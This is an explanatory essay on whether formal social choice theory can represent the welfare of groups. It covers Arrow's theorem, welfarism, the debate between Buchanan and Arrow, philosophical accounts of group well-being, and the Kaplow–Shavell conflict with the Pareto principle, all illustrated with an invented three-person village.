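# Individual and group welfare in formal social choice theory

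## How social choice theory starts from individuals

Social choice theory is the formal study of how to combine the preferences or welfare of many people into one verdict for the group. The verdict may be an election winner, a committee decision, or a ranking of tax policies by how good they are for society. The subject goes back to eighteenth-century France, where the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda studied voting methods. It took its modern form in 1951, when the American economist Kenneth Arrow published *Social Choice and Individual Values*. Arrow had both voting and economic policy in mind, and welfare economists still use his framework, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains.

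In most social choice theory, the only inputs are facts about individual people, and a society's welfare depends only on the welfare of its members. But people also describe a village, a nation or a language community as doing well or badly, and they sometimes mean more than that its members are content. Whether social choice theory can represent this kind of welfare depends partly on whether its individualism follows from the mathematics or from choices that economists could have made differently.

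### States, utilities and rankings

A hypothetical village illustrates the definitions. It has three members, Ana, Ben and Caro, and three possible futures. In Stay, they all keep living there. In Leave, all three move away and the village ends. In Bind, the village survives because the others hold Caro back. The figures are invented. Each person's number represents their well-being, meaning how well things go for them. The last column gives the group good, *g*, which represents how well the village does as a group and is not calculated from the other three numbers.

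| Social state | Ana | Ben | Caro | Group good (*g*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Leave | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Bind | 7 | 7 | 1 | 10 |

Stay, Leave and Bind are *social states*, full descriptions of how a society could be, including facts about groups. The column under each person's name gives that person's *utility function*, which assigns a number to each social state. Economists use "utility" both for how well off someone is and for what someone prefers, and the two can differ. Ana might prefer Stay to Leave out of loyalty to the village, even though she would be better off in Leave.

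A *social welfare function* assigns each social state a number for how good it is for society. One such function adds up the members' well-being, which gives 15 for Stay, 18 for Leave and 15 for Bind. Another uses the well-being of the worst-off member, which gives 5 for Stay, 6 for Leave and 1 for Bind.

An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns every possible list of individual rankings into one social ranking. Majority voting over pairs of options is the obvious rule to try. If the villagers rank the states by their own well-being, Ana and Ben put Bind first, then Leave, then Stay, while Caro puts Leave first, then Stay, then Bind. Bind beats each of the others by two votes to one. Caro drops from 6 to 1 so that Ana and Ben can gain a point each, but this doesn't affect the result because rankings don't show how large the gains and losses are.

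The term "social welfare function" can be confusing because Arrow also used it for his aggregation rules, and much of the literature followed him. In *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, d'Aspremont (1985) uses Arrow's own alternative term for these rules, "constitutions".

### The Pareto principles, welfarism and Arrow's theorem

Two principles named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto tie the social ranking to individuals. Under the *weak Pareto principle*, one state is socially better than another if every person is better off in it. In the village example, this makes Leave better than Stay, however much the end of the village might matter. The principle does not rank Bind against either of the other states, because Caro is worse off in Bind than in both. Under *Pareto indifference*, two states are equally good socially if each person is equally well off in both. A fourth state in which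 everyone reached 6 and the village survived would therefore have to rank equally with Leave.

Arrow stated the weak Pareto condition in terms of preferences. If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, society must prefer it too. He thought only someone with "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want" could object to this condition.

*Welfarism* is the stronger view that the ranking of social states depends only on individuals' utilities. To compare Stay with Leave, a welfarist compares the list (5, 5, 5) with the list (6, 6, 6), and must rank any other two states with the same two lists in the same order. The economist Amartya Sen, the view's best-known critic, also required in his definition that the ranking rise as utilities rise. d'Aspremont proves that welfarism follows from three conditions that together look weaker than it. The method must work for every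 possible set of utility functions, its verdict on two states must depend only on people's utilities in those two states, and it must satisfy Pareto indifference. This is why a separate term for the group good is hard to reconcile with the Pareto principle.

Arrow's theorem grew out of a puzzle that Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that one voter ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and another C, A, B. Two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A, so majority voting goes round in a circle. Arrow did not examine voting methods one by one. He laid down conditions and looked for rules that met them all. In the modern statement there are five:

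- the rule works for every possible list of individual rankings (unrestricted domain);
- its output is always a ranking, possibly with ties but never with a cycle (social ordering);
- it obeys the weak Pareto principle;
- there is no dictator, a person whose strict preferences always become society's;
- the social ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

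For a finite group of people and more than two options, no rule meets all five.

Arrow's theorem concerns rankings. Arrow deliberately left out strength of preference because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's. Sen later widened the framework to allow utility numbers and comparisons between people. Rules that add up utilities or give priority to the worst-off person are possible only in that wider framework.

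### Three claims under one name

People call all this "individualistic", and the word covers three claims that are easy to run together.

*Methodological individualism* is the claim that only individuals choose, so what a parliament or a firm does is explained by its members' choices and the rules that combine them. Because this is a claim about explanation, it does not imply that people are selfish or that groups are unreal. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock say explicitly in *The Calculus of Consent*, a classic of the approach, that their logic does not rest on narrow self-interest. In *Is There Progress in Normative Economics?*, Mongin finds welfare economists of the 1950s confusing methodological individualism with the view that groups are unreal.

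*Normative individualism* is the claim that only individuals are ultimate units of moral concern. It is independent of the claim that only individuals act. A historian can believe that only individuals act and still think the death of a language is a loss beyond any loss to its speakers, while someone else can believe that states and companies make real decisions of their own but that these organizations matter only for the sake of people.

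*Welfarism* is the claim that individual utilities are all the information needed to judge social outcomes. Sen uses an example, which d'Aspremont retells with numbers, to show how much information this excludes. A rich person has a utility of 10 and a poor person 4, and a redistributive tax would change these to 8 and 7. In a second case, a cheerful, healthy motorcyclist has a utility of 10 and a poor, ill and morose pedestrian has 4. The motorcyclist falls into a ditch, breaks his bike and is badly bruised. The pedestrian did not cause the fall but enjoys it enormously, and the utilities again become 8 and 7. A welfarist who favours the tax must therefore also count the accident as an improvement.

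Most people who refuse to do so think that the source of the pedestrian's pleasure matters, and are not worried about any group. One can therefore give up welfarism and remain a normative individualist, and the formalism allows for this. In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) explain that the number attached to each person need not be a utility, although each column still belongs to an individual. The number might record life expectancy, a set of opportunities, or, as capability theorists propose, what the person is able to do and be.

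A person's preferences can also reflect more than their own well-being, and this gap matters more for groups. On Arrow's account, a person's ranking reflects both "tastes" in private consumption and "values" about how society should be. Suppose Ana, Ben and Caro would each be better off under Leave, but all prefer Stay because they care so much for the village. Weak Pareto then ranks Stay above Leave if applied to their preferences, and Leave above Stay if applied to their well-being. So the group's good can affect the social ranking without a column of its own, as long as the members care about it. It is harder to say whether this represents the group's welfare or just its members' opinions of it. If they stopped caring, the village's good would no longer affect the ranking, even if nothing about the village had changed.

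### Respect for preferences as an added assumption

The individualism of welfare economics has a date and a place in the argument. The social welfare function comes from the American economist Bergson (1938), in *A reformulation of certain aspects of welfare economics*. In principle such a function can take as an argument any variable that affects how well a society does. Bergson's working version, which he called the Economic Welfare Function, was narrower. With *n* people, Mongin writes it in essence as

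E = E(x₁, l₁, x₂, l₂, …, xₙ, lₙ),

where xⱼ lists the amounts of each commodity that person *j* consumes and lⱼ the amounts of labour that person *j* supplies to each line of production. E goes up with consumption and down with labour. There are no utilities in it. An official who thought theatre better for people than beer could write down an E that valued a theatre ticket above a crate of beer for everyone, whatever their tastes. By the same token, nothing in the mathematics would prevent someone from adding *g* to the list.

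Utilities come in with a further value judgment, that the ranking should respect individual preferences. Bergson stated this separately. Once it is in place, E becomes

W(U₁, U₂, …, Uₙ),

where Uⱼ represents the preferences of person *j* and W rises whenever any one of the U's rises. Economists then usually add that each person cares only about his or her own consumption and work, so that Uⱼ depends on xⱼ and lⱼ alone. These are two separate restrictions. The move from E to W removes the good of the group as a direct influence on the social ranking. The assumption about self-regarding tastes removes it from people's preferences as well.

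Paul Samuelson, who developed the idea in his *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947), was just as open about this. One of his conditions, which d'Aspremont identifies with Pareto indifference, is that social welfare stays the same when a change leaves each individual on the same indifference curve as before, and so no better or worse off in their own judgment. Samuelson also told the "new welfare economists" of the 1930s, who hoped to avoid ethics by relying only on Pareto's criterion, that they made ethical assumptions like everybody else, though more general and less controversial ones.

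Economists argued for a long time about how much this assumption commits them to. Arrow claimed that his theorem ruled out Bergson's function. Bergson, Samuelson and the British economist Ian Little replied that they worked with one given set of tastes, not every possible set, and that the theorem was about politics. In the 1970s other theorists proved versions of it for a single set of tastes. They replaced independence with a neutrality condition, which requires that if each person ranks two pairs of states the same way, society must also rank both pairs the same way.

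Samuelson thought the neutrality condition absurd and gave an example to show why. Two people share 100 chocolates, and society prefers giving them 99 and 1 to giving them 100 and 0. Society's preference here matches the second person's and not the first's. Under neutrality it must do so whenever the two disagree, until the second person has all the chocolates. Mongin agrees that the condition is unattractive but replies that Samuelson had to accept it, because it follows from using W without comparing one person's utility with another's. Mongin's logic seems right. But the example also shows what Samuelson wanted. On d'Aspremont's reading, he agreed with Sen that an ethical observer should consider features of social states other than utilities. If so, one of the founders of the standard function was not a thorough welfarist.

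### Buchanan's complaint and Arrow's answer

James Buchanan, who later won a Nobel Prize for his economic analysis of politics, made the opposite criticism, that the theory was not individualistic enough. In *The Pure Theory of Government Finance*, Buchanan (1949) contrasted two views of the state. In the "organismic" view, the state is like a single creature, with its own purpose and a social welfare to maximise. In the individualistic view, which Buchanan held, it is an arrangement through which people satisfy some of their wants together. The Fraser Institute's *The Individualistic Approach to Fiscal Policy* (2023) opens with a passage stating that "the state has no ends other than those of its individual members." Buchanan also made the practical objection that telling a finance ministry to maximise social utility gives it almost no guidance on what to tax or where to spend.

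Buchanan thought Arrow's book revived the idea of society as an organism. Arrow had asked for a social ranking that is rational in much the way that a person's ranking is. Buchanan (1954), in *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets*, objected that this transfers a property of individual choice to collective choice. In his view, we expect consistent rankings of a single chooser, so anyone who demands them from society is already treating society as one being. He wrote that voting and markets rest on a philosophy that "presumes no social utility" (quoted in DBx 2017, *Quotation of the Day…*). Buchanan and Tullock later concluded in *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, that group decisions result from people making separate choices under rules they have agreed on. On this view, there is no reason to expect the results to be ordered or to think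 order desirable, so Condorcet's cycle is not a failure.

The complaint points to an oddity in the framework. All the inputs belong to individuals, but the output has the form of a single subject's preferences.

Bergson answered that the ranking belongs to a person, so nobody has to believe in a social mind. In his view, the welfare economist advises a citizen or an official, and that person's judgments about society ought to be consistent. He thought Arrow's analysis fitted the official, whose job is to carry out other citizens' values by some rule of collective decision. d'Aspremont and Gevers report that Arrow agreed with this reading in the 1963 second edition of his book.

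In 1951 Arrow had defended consistency only by saying that the social ranking must "reflect rational choice-making", which Buchanan disputed. In his direct reply in 1963, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow gave a different reason: if the social ranking is transitive (A above B and B above C means A above C), the final choice does not depend on the path by which the group reaches it. He did not develop the idea, but Charles Plott did ten years later. Suppose Condorcet's three voters decide in stages. If they first choose between A and B, and separately between B and C, the winners are A and B, and A wins the final. If they first choose between A and C, and separately between B and C, the winners are C and B, and B wins the final. The voters' preferences are the same in both cases, so whoever sets the agenda can determine the result.

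This is a good reason to want consistency, and it does not assume that society has aims of its own. But it supports a weaker requirement than Arrow needed. Plott's analysis showed that path independence requires only strict social preference, not indifference, to be transitive. Sen found that this relaxed requirement is compatible with Arrow's other conditions. The resulting escape from Arrow's theorem is hardly attractive, though, because Allan Gibbard then showed that every rule meeting these conditions is an oligarchy, in which some set of people get their way whenever they all strictly agree, and any one of them can block a strict social preference against his or her own.

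The reply does not fully answer Buchanan either. He can say that if everyone has agreed to the agenda along with the other rules, an outcome is no worse for depending on it. Path dependence is a fault only if the outcome is supposed to reflect the voters' preferences and not the procedure, and that is close to the point in dispute. Arrow showed that one can ask for a coherent social ranking without believing in a social organism, but not that the ranking measures the good of anything beyond the people in the society.

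The Fraser Institute's *The “Organismic” versus the Individualistic Conception of Collective Choice* attributes to Buchanan both the view that only individuals make choices and the view that only individuals experience gains and losses. The first view does not establish the second, so Buchanan's side of the argument also has a gap. A newborn baby makes no choices in the sense used in rational choice theory, but it can still do well or badly. If a village cannot do well or badly, there must be some reason other than its inability to choose.

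## What it would mean for a group to fare well or badly

Philosophers have written very little about what it is for a group to do well, though they have written a great deal about what makes a person's life go well. Yet people often act for the sake of a family, a team or a university department. Wiland (2022), in *What Is Group Well-Being?*, sets out four views, only one of which matches economists' usual assumption about a society and its members. He does not choose between them, partly because he expects different kinds of group to need different accounts.

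### Four views

Suppose a group has *n* members. Let w₁, …, wₙ be their levels of well-being, and let z stand for anything else that might matter to how the group does, such as its profits or its success in its mission. Wiland's four views differ on which of these determine the group good, *g*.

| View | Formula | A group it might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminativism | there is no *g* | a queue |
| Reductive view | *g* = f(w₁, …, wₙ) | a population |
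| Partialism | *g* = f(w₁, …, wₙ, z) | a university department |
| Independent view | *g* = f(z) | a firm |

An eliminativist accepts that groups exist but denies that anything is good or bad for them. Wiland finds this plausible for the people waiting outside a Walmart before it opens. Each of them could be better or worse off, and "the queue is miserable" is a handy way to describe how they are doing, but nothing beyond the individuals could become better off.

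On the reductive view, the members' well-being alone determines the group's well-being. This view suits a population that researchers treat simply as a collection of individuals, as when they compare average happiness in two countries. For such groups, it is close to eliminativism. The philosopher Wayne Sumner, whom Wiland quotes, held that talk of a group's welfare is either a metaphor or a way of referring to the collective well-being of its members. Either way, *g* adds no information to the list of individual numbers.

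At the other extreme, the independent view holds that a group's well-being does not consist even partly in the well-being of its members. A company's well-being might consist in its profitability or market share, for example. The well-being of the company and its staff could still rise and fall together. Wiland imagines a manufacturer whose well-being consists only in making a lot of widgets. A plague is bad for the workers, and it is bad for the manufacturer too because sick workers make fewer widgets. This link is compatible with the independent view because it is causal, and the view is only about what the firm's well-being consists in. The view also allows *g* to depend on facts about members other than their well-being. If a group did better simply by being bigger (a theory Wiland offers only as an illustration), a new member would benefit it by joining, however unhappy she was.

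Partialism lies in between, holding that a group's welfare depends partly on its members' welfare. For example, a department might do better when its members' lives go better and also when it succeeds in its mission. Two departments could then be equally well off even if one has happier members and the other is better at its work. Wiland calls both partialism and the independent view "non-reductive".

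In the hypothetical village, everyone gains a point in moving from Stay to Leave, while *g* falls from 10 to 0. This rules out any function that rises when every member's well-being rises, but an odd enough function could still assign 10 to the list (5, 5, 5) and 0 to (6, 6, 6). Ruling out the reductive view entirely requires a second comparison. If the village does better in a state where everyone has 6 and it survives than it does in Leave, where everyone also has 6, then its well-being is not a function of its members' well-being, because no function can assign two different numbers to the same list.

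### Tests for adding and averaging

The philosopher Ben Bradley considered several reductive formulas in his book *Well-Being* (2015), and Wiland recounts his tests of them. The simplest adds up the members' well-being, but it favours large groups too much. A billion people who are extremely well off, at 100 each, have a total of 100 billion. A group of 101 billion people whose lives are barely good, at 1 each, has a total of 101 billion, so it counts as better off.

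Averaging avoids this result but has a problem of its own. Bradley compares a population of 100 moderately well-off people with one of 99 unhappy people plus George, who is extraordinarily well off. Suppose, using invented figures, that everyone in the first population has a welfare of 50, while in the second the unhappy people have 10 and George has 5,000. The second population has the higher average, 59.9 against 50, although everyone in it except George is worse off than anyone in the first. Bradley doubts that the second population is better off. He also rejects the median, and in the end he accepts averaging as the most plausible view about populations, for want of a better one.

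Wiland concludes that a group's well-being must also depend on other factors. If this means factors besides the members' well-being, the example doesn't show it. A formula that gives less weight to gains at higher levels can handle George's case. If we average the square roots of the numbers, the first population scores about 7.1 and the second about 3.8. George is therefore a problem for simple averaging but not for the reductive view as a whole. Wiland also makes the more general point that a whole can lack properties that all its parts have, so a group might do badly while every member does well. This is a good reason to ask for an argument for the reductive view, but it doesn't refute the view.

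*Group well-being and the consciousness requirement* (Takahashi 2026) describes a company that raises salaries and dividends for no good reason. All its employees and stockholders are better off, but the company is losing assets, and it seems accurate to say that this is bad for the company. If so, the company's well-being does not always rise when its members' well-being rises.

A defender of the reductive view could reply that the example leaves out future members. The company will have less money next year, and next year's employees and stockholders may be worse off because of the present generosity. To rule this out, one has to suppose that nobody ever loses, perhaps because everyone finds an equally good job and investment when the company closes. But then it is less obvious that anything bad has happened. People who still think something bad has happened probably already believe that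 the company has a good of its own.

### Whether a group's success benefits its members

So far the question has been whether members' well-being is part of the group's. Wiland calls this relation *bottom-up dependence*. In *top-down dependence*, the group's well-being is part of its members' well-being, so you are better off simply because your department is thriving. Both can hold at once, provided each is weak enough that a benefit passing back and forth between member and group does not grow without limit.

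Nearly everyone agrees that people tend to do better when their groups do better, but this is not enough for top-down dependence. Suppose a toxic administrator leaves Pat's department and the department improves. Pat may be better off only because she wanted it to improve. In that case, she benefits from having a desire satisfied, and the desire could have been about anything. Someone who badly wants scientists to classify Pluto as a planet would benefit in the same way if they did so.

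Top-down dependence requires that a group's *well-being* directly affect its members' well-being, without passing through their experiences, desires or other individual features. A personal good that involves a group doesn't by itself meet this requirement. If playing baseball were part of a good life, nobody could have that good without a team, but a player would have it whether the team was thriving or falling apart.

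Wiland tries to isolate the effect of a group's success on a member's welfare by imagining a cross-country race between the Arkansas and BYU university teams. Each team has seven runners, and only the five fastest count towards the score unless there is a tie. Arkansas wins, and the sixth runners on both teams finish in the same time, so their individual achievements are identical. The Arkansas runner might still be better off because she wanted Arkansas to win and enjoys the victory. Wiland therefore supposes that the BYU runner grew up in Arkansas, has followed its teams for years, and is just as pleased. The two women now have the same achievement, satisfied desires and pleasure, but only one belongs to the winning team. Wiland finds it at least plausible that she benefits in a way the other does not, though he admits that others may see the case differently.

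Even those who share his intuition can explain it without team well-being. Lovett and Riedener (2021), in *Group Agents and Moral Status*, deny that organisations have any welfare, but they hold that it is good for people to take part in successful collective action. The Arkansas runner's team succeeded, and the BYU runner's team failed. Success, like playing baseball together, is a fact about the team, but it need not be a fact about the team's well-being. It is debatable whether a runner whose time did not count took part in the victory, but if she did not, it is also less clear that she gained from it. The race therefore gives some support to the idea that membership matters in itself, and much less to the idea that the team has a well-being in which its members share.

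Wiland does better against an argument from caring. Most people would agree that if you did not care about your department at all, its success would not benefit you. It is tempting to infer that the success benefits you only by satisfying your desire. Wiland separates two claims here:

- The department's good is good for you merely *in virtue of* your caring about it.
- The department's good is good for you only *on the condition that* you care about it.

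Only the first excludes top-down dependence. An excellent espresso machine is good for you only if nobody is torturing you, but the absence of torture is not what makes the machine good for you. Likewise, the department's success might benefit you only if you care, without your caring being the source of the benefit. Lovett and Riedener's account of participation has a similar structure. In their view, an enslaved chef who cooks for a successful restaurant gains nothing from its success as a group, because participation is good only for people who endorse it.

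Another objection, which the philosopher Daniel Haybron put in roughly these terms, is that a person's welfare should not depend on what anyone else is like, or it would be alien to that person. Wiland answers that a group I belong to is not someone else, because "we" is a first-person pronoun just as "I" is, and that a hand is not alien to the body it partly makes up. This reply is most convincing for groups that people identify with. Wiland also suggests that an injury to the working class might injure a worker who cares nothing about it, and that the erosion of a people's political rights might harm a citizen who never notices. But that citizen has lost something individually, so the second example does not require the people as a whole to have any well-being.

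### The argument from consciousness

Every view except eliminativism presupposes that a group can have well-being. Lovett and Riedener argue that organisations cannot, because only conscious beings have welfare and organisations are not *phenomenally conscious*, which means that there is nothing it is like to be one. The premise that only conscious beings have welfare follows from hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain contribute to welfare, if pleasure and pain are feelings. It also follows from theories on which friendship, knowledge and personal projects improve a life only when the person endorses them, if endorsing something means feeling positively towards it. Lovett and Riedener think that some theory of this kind is true.

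Takahashi accepts the first premise for the sake of argument and attacks the second, the *consciousness requirement*. Many philosophers who accept the requirement do not accept the theories that would support it. On the theories they do accept, Takahashi argues, organised groups already have well-being:

- On a *desire-satisfaction theory*, a subject does better to the extent that what it desires is the case. Firms and charities have aims, plans and projects, which arise from their decision procedures and not simply from their members' wishes. These are desires or something close to them. Functionalist theories of mind support this, because they define a desire by the role it plays in a system and not by what the system consists of.
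- On an *objective-list theory*, certain things are good for a subject whether or not it wants them. Most lists include achievement, and groups achieve things. Some groups may also have knowledge and virtue, though this is less clear.
- On *attitudinal hedonism*, the pleasure that matters is the attitude of being pleased about something. If groups can have desires, they can probably have this attitude too.

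Takahashi assumes that the same theory of well-being holds for every subject, so whatever makes a person better off also makes a group better off if the group can have it. The argument favours a non-reductive view, because if a firm's desires are not a function of its members' desires, how well the firm's desires are satisfied is unlikely to be a function of how well its members are doing.

Lee (2025), in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, challenges this reasoning most directly. Lee holds that being a welfare subject, a thing with a level of welfare, just is having the capacity for consciousness. This view is compatible with saying that thermostats and bacteria have desires and that welfare consists in satisfied desires, as long as only conscious beings benefit from having their desires satisfied. Lee compares this to weight and mass. An object's weight depends on its mass, but an object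 under no gravitational force has mass and no weight. Similarly, an organisation could have satisfied desires and no welfare.

Takahashi's argument therefore needs the further premise that anything that can have the ingredients of well-being can also have well-being. Lee's position is consistent without this premise, though many people would find it natural. Lee also asks whether you are doing better or worse than McDonald's. This question seems misplaced, whereas the same question about a neighbour does not. Corporations have interests in a loose sense, such as attracting investors, but a liver also does well when free of toxins, and a beehive flourishes when its population is healthy. Lee thinks it plausible that none of the three is a welfare subject.

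The comparison with livers is a fair answer to anyone who relies only on the way people talk. It is less effective against Takahashi, because corporations, unlike livers, have plans. Defenders of the consciousness requirement, however, have had trouble justifying it. Bradford (2023), in *Consciousness and Welfare Subjectivity*, argues that many philosophers tacitly accept it without a compelling rationale. Lee suggests that, because consciousness concerns how things feel *for* a subject and welfare concerns how good they are *for* a subject, perhaps only a subject in the first sense can be one in the second. Lee calls this thought speculative. The disagreement about organisations largely depends on whether one finds it convincing.

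Takahashi also argues that groups might have well-being even if felt pleasure is all that matters. In Takahashi's example, a traumatic accident leaves Daisy conscious and able to talk with people, but unable to feel pleasure or pain or form desires. She is worse off than before, which seems to require that she still have a level of well-being, namely zero. So a subject can have well-being without being able to do well or badly. Lee reaches the same conclusion about zero welfare from a similar case. But Daisy is conscious, so her case gives no reason to think that a firm has a level of zero, as she does, rather than no level at all, like a chair. A firm that was permanently at zero would also be of little use in social choice theory, because with a fixed set of people and groups, adding zero to the total in every social state leaves the ranking of the states unchanged.

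### A counterexample and a weaker requirement

Takahashi's counterexample to the consciousness requirement is a man called Ian, who loses the capacity for consciousness at age five because of brain damage. Thirty years later he recovers and lives normally for five years, until another accident causes him to lose it again. After another thirty years he recovers and has five more good years before he dies at 75. We can say that his life as a whole was unfortunate for him, so he has lifetime well-being. Yet it is unclear that Ian, considered over his whole life, has the capacity for consciousness, because he has it for only 15 of his 75 years.

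In place of the original requirement Takahashi proposes a weaker one:

*x* has well-being only if *x* has the capacity for consciousness or some part of *x* has well-being.

Ian passes because his first five years count as a part of him that has well-being. Takahashi relies here on perdurantism, the theory that things have parts in time as well as in space. To show that this part of Ian has well-being, Takahashi imagines a twin, Ivan, who is just like Ian up to the age of five and dies in the first accident. Ivan plainly had well-being. Ian's first five years are intrinsically the same as Ivan's whole life, and what happened to Ian afterwards should make no difference to whether they have well-being too. Takahashi then extends the idea from parts in time to parts in space. Most organisations pass the new test because they have people as parts, while apples and chairs still fail.

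The step from time to space looks doubtful, since a house with one robust wall is not a robust house. Takahashi replies that the new requirement only loosens a necessary condition. Passing it does not prove that a thing has well-being, and if the stricter requirement is true, the looser one must be true as well. But the looser requirement may admit too much. If any collection of objects makes up a further object, as some philosophers believe, then a person together with a nearby lamp post would pass. Takahashi accepts that the requirement would then need a restriction on what counts as a part. Lee has a different worry, that a rule of the form "either this or that" is unsatisfying unless something explains what the two alternatives have in common. Takahashi suggests that in both cases the thing has consciousness somewhere within it.

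Ian is also not a very strong counterexample. The simplest repair to the original requirement is that a subject must have the capacity for consciousness at some time in its existence, which would include Ian but exclude organisations. Takahashi anticipates a similar reply and objects that it doesn't explain why having well-being at some times should give Ian well-being over a lifetime. But the explanation seems easy: the well-being of a life consists largely in the well-being of the times within it. A company that was never conscious would have no times at which it had well-being. The case for organisations having well-being therefore rests mainly on Takahashi's argument from theories of well-being, which does not depend on Ian.

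If that argument works, it still leaves open what a group's well-being consists in. In *The Good Life & Group Agents*, a Syracuse University dissertation that Bradley supervised, Patterson (2025) argues that group agents are genuine subjects of well-being and that their well-being need not match any simple function of their members' well-being. Patterson's account is perfectionist, meaning that it ties well-being to the exercise of a subject's capacities. A group agent's good involves its capacity to realise its "narrative self-identity", roughly its own story of what it is, through autonomous action. On this account, a charity that grew rich by abandoning its purpose might not be doing well.

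Takahashi and Patterson defend the idea that organised groups have well-being, and these might include a village with a council. A language community has no procedure for making decisions, so it is hard to see how it could have desires apart from those of its speakers. Yet people often have such communities in mind when they speak of a good that goes beyond individuals. Wiland suspects that organisation matters less than this contrast suggests, and that a group's aims matter more. He thinks that the well-being of Apple and that of the loosely connected chess players of Washington Square Park are both rather independent of their members' well-being. The well-being of a group and that of its members are most likely to depend on each other, he thinks, in families, schools and unions, which exist to look after their members and with which members tend to identify. He gives no argument for these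 claims.

### Well-being and moral status

Even if a company has well-being, people may not owe it what they owe a person. Lovett and Riedener define *full moral status* as the ability to make every kind of moral claim a human being can make. Organisations do not seem to have it. Goldman Sachs has no moral right to vote, and when a court considered breaking up Standard Oil, the company could not have pleaded a right to life. Yet it seems possible to wrong the University of Oxford by breaking a promise to it, or to owe gratitude to the orphanage that raised you.

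Lovett and Riedener argue that a theory which bases all moral claims on welfare cannot explain why organisations have some of the claims that people have but not others. If organisations have no welfare, then on this theory they have no claims. If they have welfare because they have desires, they have all the claims that people have, because taking away their vote or breaking them up frustrates their desires just as breaking a promise to them does.

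They accept the second option and explain a group's apparent claims by its members' interests. On their theory, a person has a claim against you when that person's legitimate interest in what you do far outweighs the legitimate interests on the other side. If you promise Oxford a new graduate programme and never start work, you make it harder for the university to act successfully, which harms the people who have an interest in taking part in its work. The account explains why the promise still binds you after all the original staff have left, since their successors have the same interest. It also explains why sending each professor a little money would not make up for the failure. John D. Rockefeller may have had an interest in keeping Standard Oil whole, but the interests of competitors and consumers outweighed it.

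This last step suggests that the original dilemma is less strict than Lovett and Riedener make it. If the interests of consumers can outweigh Rockefeller's interest in the survival of Standard Oil, they might also outweigh the company's own interest, if it had one. An organisation could then have welfare that counts morally without having a person's right to life. Takahashi is inclined to give groups partial moral status of this sort, but doesn't argue for the view. Such status might include claims not to be lied to or have contracts with them broken.

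According to Briggs (2012), in *The Normative Standing of Group Agents*, Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that we ought morally to give group agents legal rights and responsibilities. They do not base this on the groups' welfare. Lee cites them as suggesting that something is good only if it is good for sentient beings.

It is harder to deny any connection between well-being and moral concern. According to Lee, nearly everyone agrees that being a welfare subject is enough for some moral status. If that is right, normative individualists cannot grant that a village has well-being in the full sense and then ignore it. They have to say that the village does well or badly only in the way a plant does, which is how Lovett and Riedener understand the "interests" of Goldman Sachs. An economist could still measure that condition as *g*, but the measurement would give no reason to count *g* for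 its own sake in ranking social states.

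## Adding group welfare as a separate term, and the conflict with the Pareto principle

The simplest way to include a group's good in the formalism is to add it to the well-being of the members. If the *n* members have levels of well-being w₁, …, wₙ, the social welfare function becomes

F = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ + λg,

where λ (lambda) is a positive number that fixes how much the group good counts. If λ is 0.5, a unit of *g* counts as much as half a point of well-being for one person. This assumes that we can compare a village's good with a person's well-being, but adding up different people's well-being already takes an assumption of the same kind.

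Bergson's general definition of a social welfare function allows a separate term for group welfare, *g*. Such a function, F, gives every social state a number, so its ranking is complete and has no cycles. F also rises whenever one person's well-being rises and everything else, including *g*, stays the same. F can still violate the weak Pareto principle, because that principle compares whole states, and *g* can fall from one state to another while everyone's well-being rises.

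| Social state | Sum of well-being | Group good (*g*) | F with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| Leave | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Bind | 15 | 10 | 20 |

In the hypothetical village, F ranks Stay above Leave, although Ana, Ben and Caro would each be one point better off in Leave. Their gains total three points, but the village would lose ten units of *g*, which count for five points at λ = 0.5. In general, Stay scores 15 + 10λ and Leave scores 18. The two states tie at λ = 0.3, which already violates the weak Pareto principle, and Stay ranks higher at any larger λ.

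A *holist*, someone who thinks that a group's good counts for its own sake and does not reduce to the good of its members, cannot avoid the conflict by choosing a small λ. These three states give no violation when λ is below 0.3, but violations appear once we consider a wider range of states.

### The Kaplow–Shavell theorem

The legal economists Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, showed that the conflict is general. They were mainly interested in principles of fairness, such as making the punishment fit the crime, but their proof covers anything other than utilities that might affect a social ranking. In their 1999 working paper, *Any Non-Individualistic Social Welfare Function Violates the Pareto Principle*, they had called the functions they criticised "non-individualistic". The term fits λ*g* better than it fits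 most of their targets, since a principle of just punishment is about individuals.

In the proof, U(x) is the list of everyone's utilities (their levels of well-being) in state x. The proof assumes that there is some divisible good, such as money, and that everyone is better off if each person gets the same extra amount of it.

1. Suppose that F depends on something besides utilities. Then there are two states x and y with U(x) = U(y) but F(x) > F(y). Without such a pair, F would give the same number to any two states with the same utilities, and we could calculate it from the utilities alone.
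2. Change y by giving each person a small extra amount δ (delta) of the good, and call the result y′. Everyone is better off in y′ than in y, and so better off than in x.
3. Suppose that F is *continuous* in this good, which means that we can make the change in F as small as we like by making δ small enough. Since F(x) is greater than F(y) by some definite amount, F(x) is still greater than F(y′) when δ is small enough.
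4. F therefore ranks x above y′, although everyone is better off in y′. This violates the weak Pareto principle.

Everyone in the village has a well-being of 6 in both Leave and a fourth state, Revive, but in Revive the village survives with a *g* of 10. With λ = 0.5, Revive scores 23 and Leave scores 18. If we raise everyone's well-being in Leave by δ, its score becomes 18 + 3δ, which is less than 23 whenever δ is below 5/3. If δ is 1, for example, everyone has 7 in the improved version of Leave and 6 in Revive, but F still ranks Revive higher, by 23 to 21.

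In general, the violation occurs whenever δ is below λ times the difference in *g*, divided by the number of people. With λ = 0.03, the limit is 0.1 of a point per person. A smaller λ reduces the sacrifices, but no positive λ eliminates them.

On the reductive view, *g* would be the same in Revive and Leave, and F would just be a more complicated welfarist formula. The theorem is therefore a problem only for partialism and the independent view.

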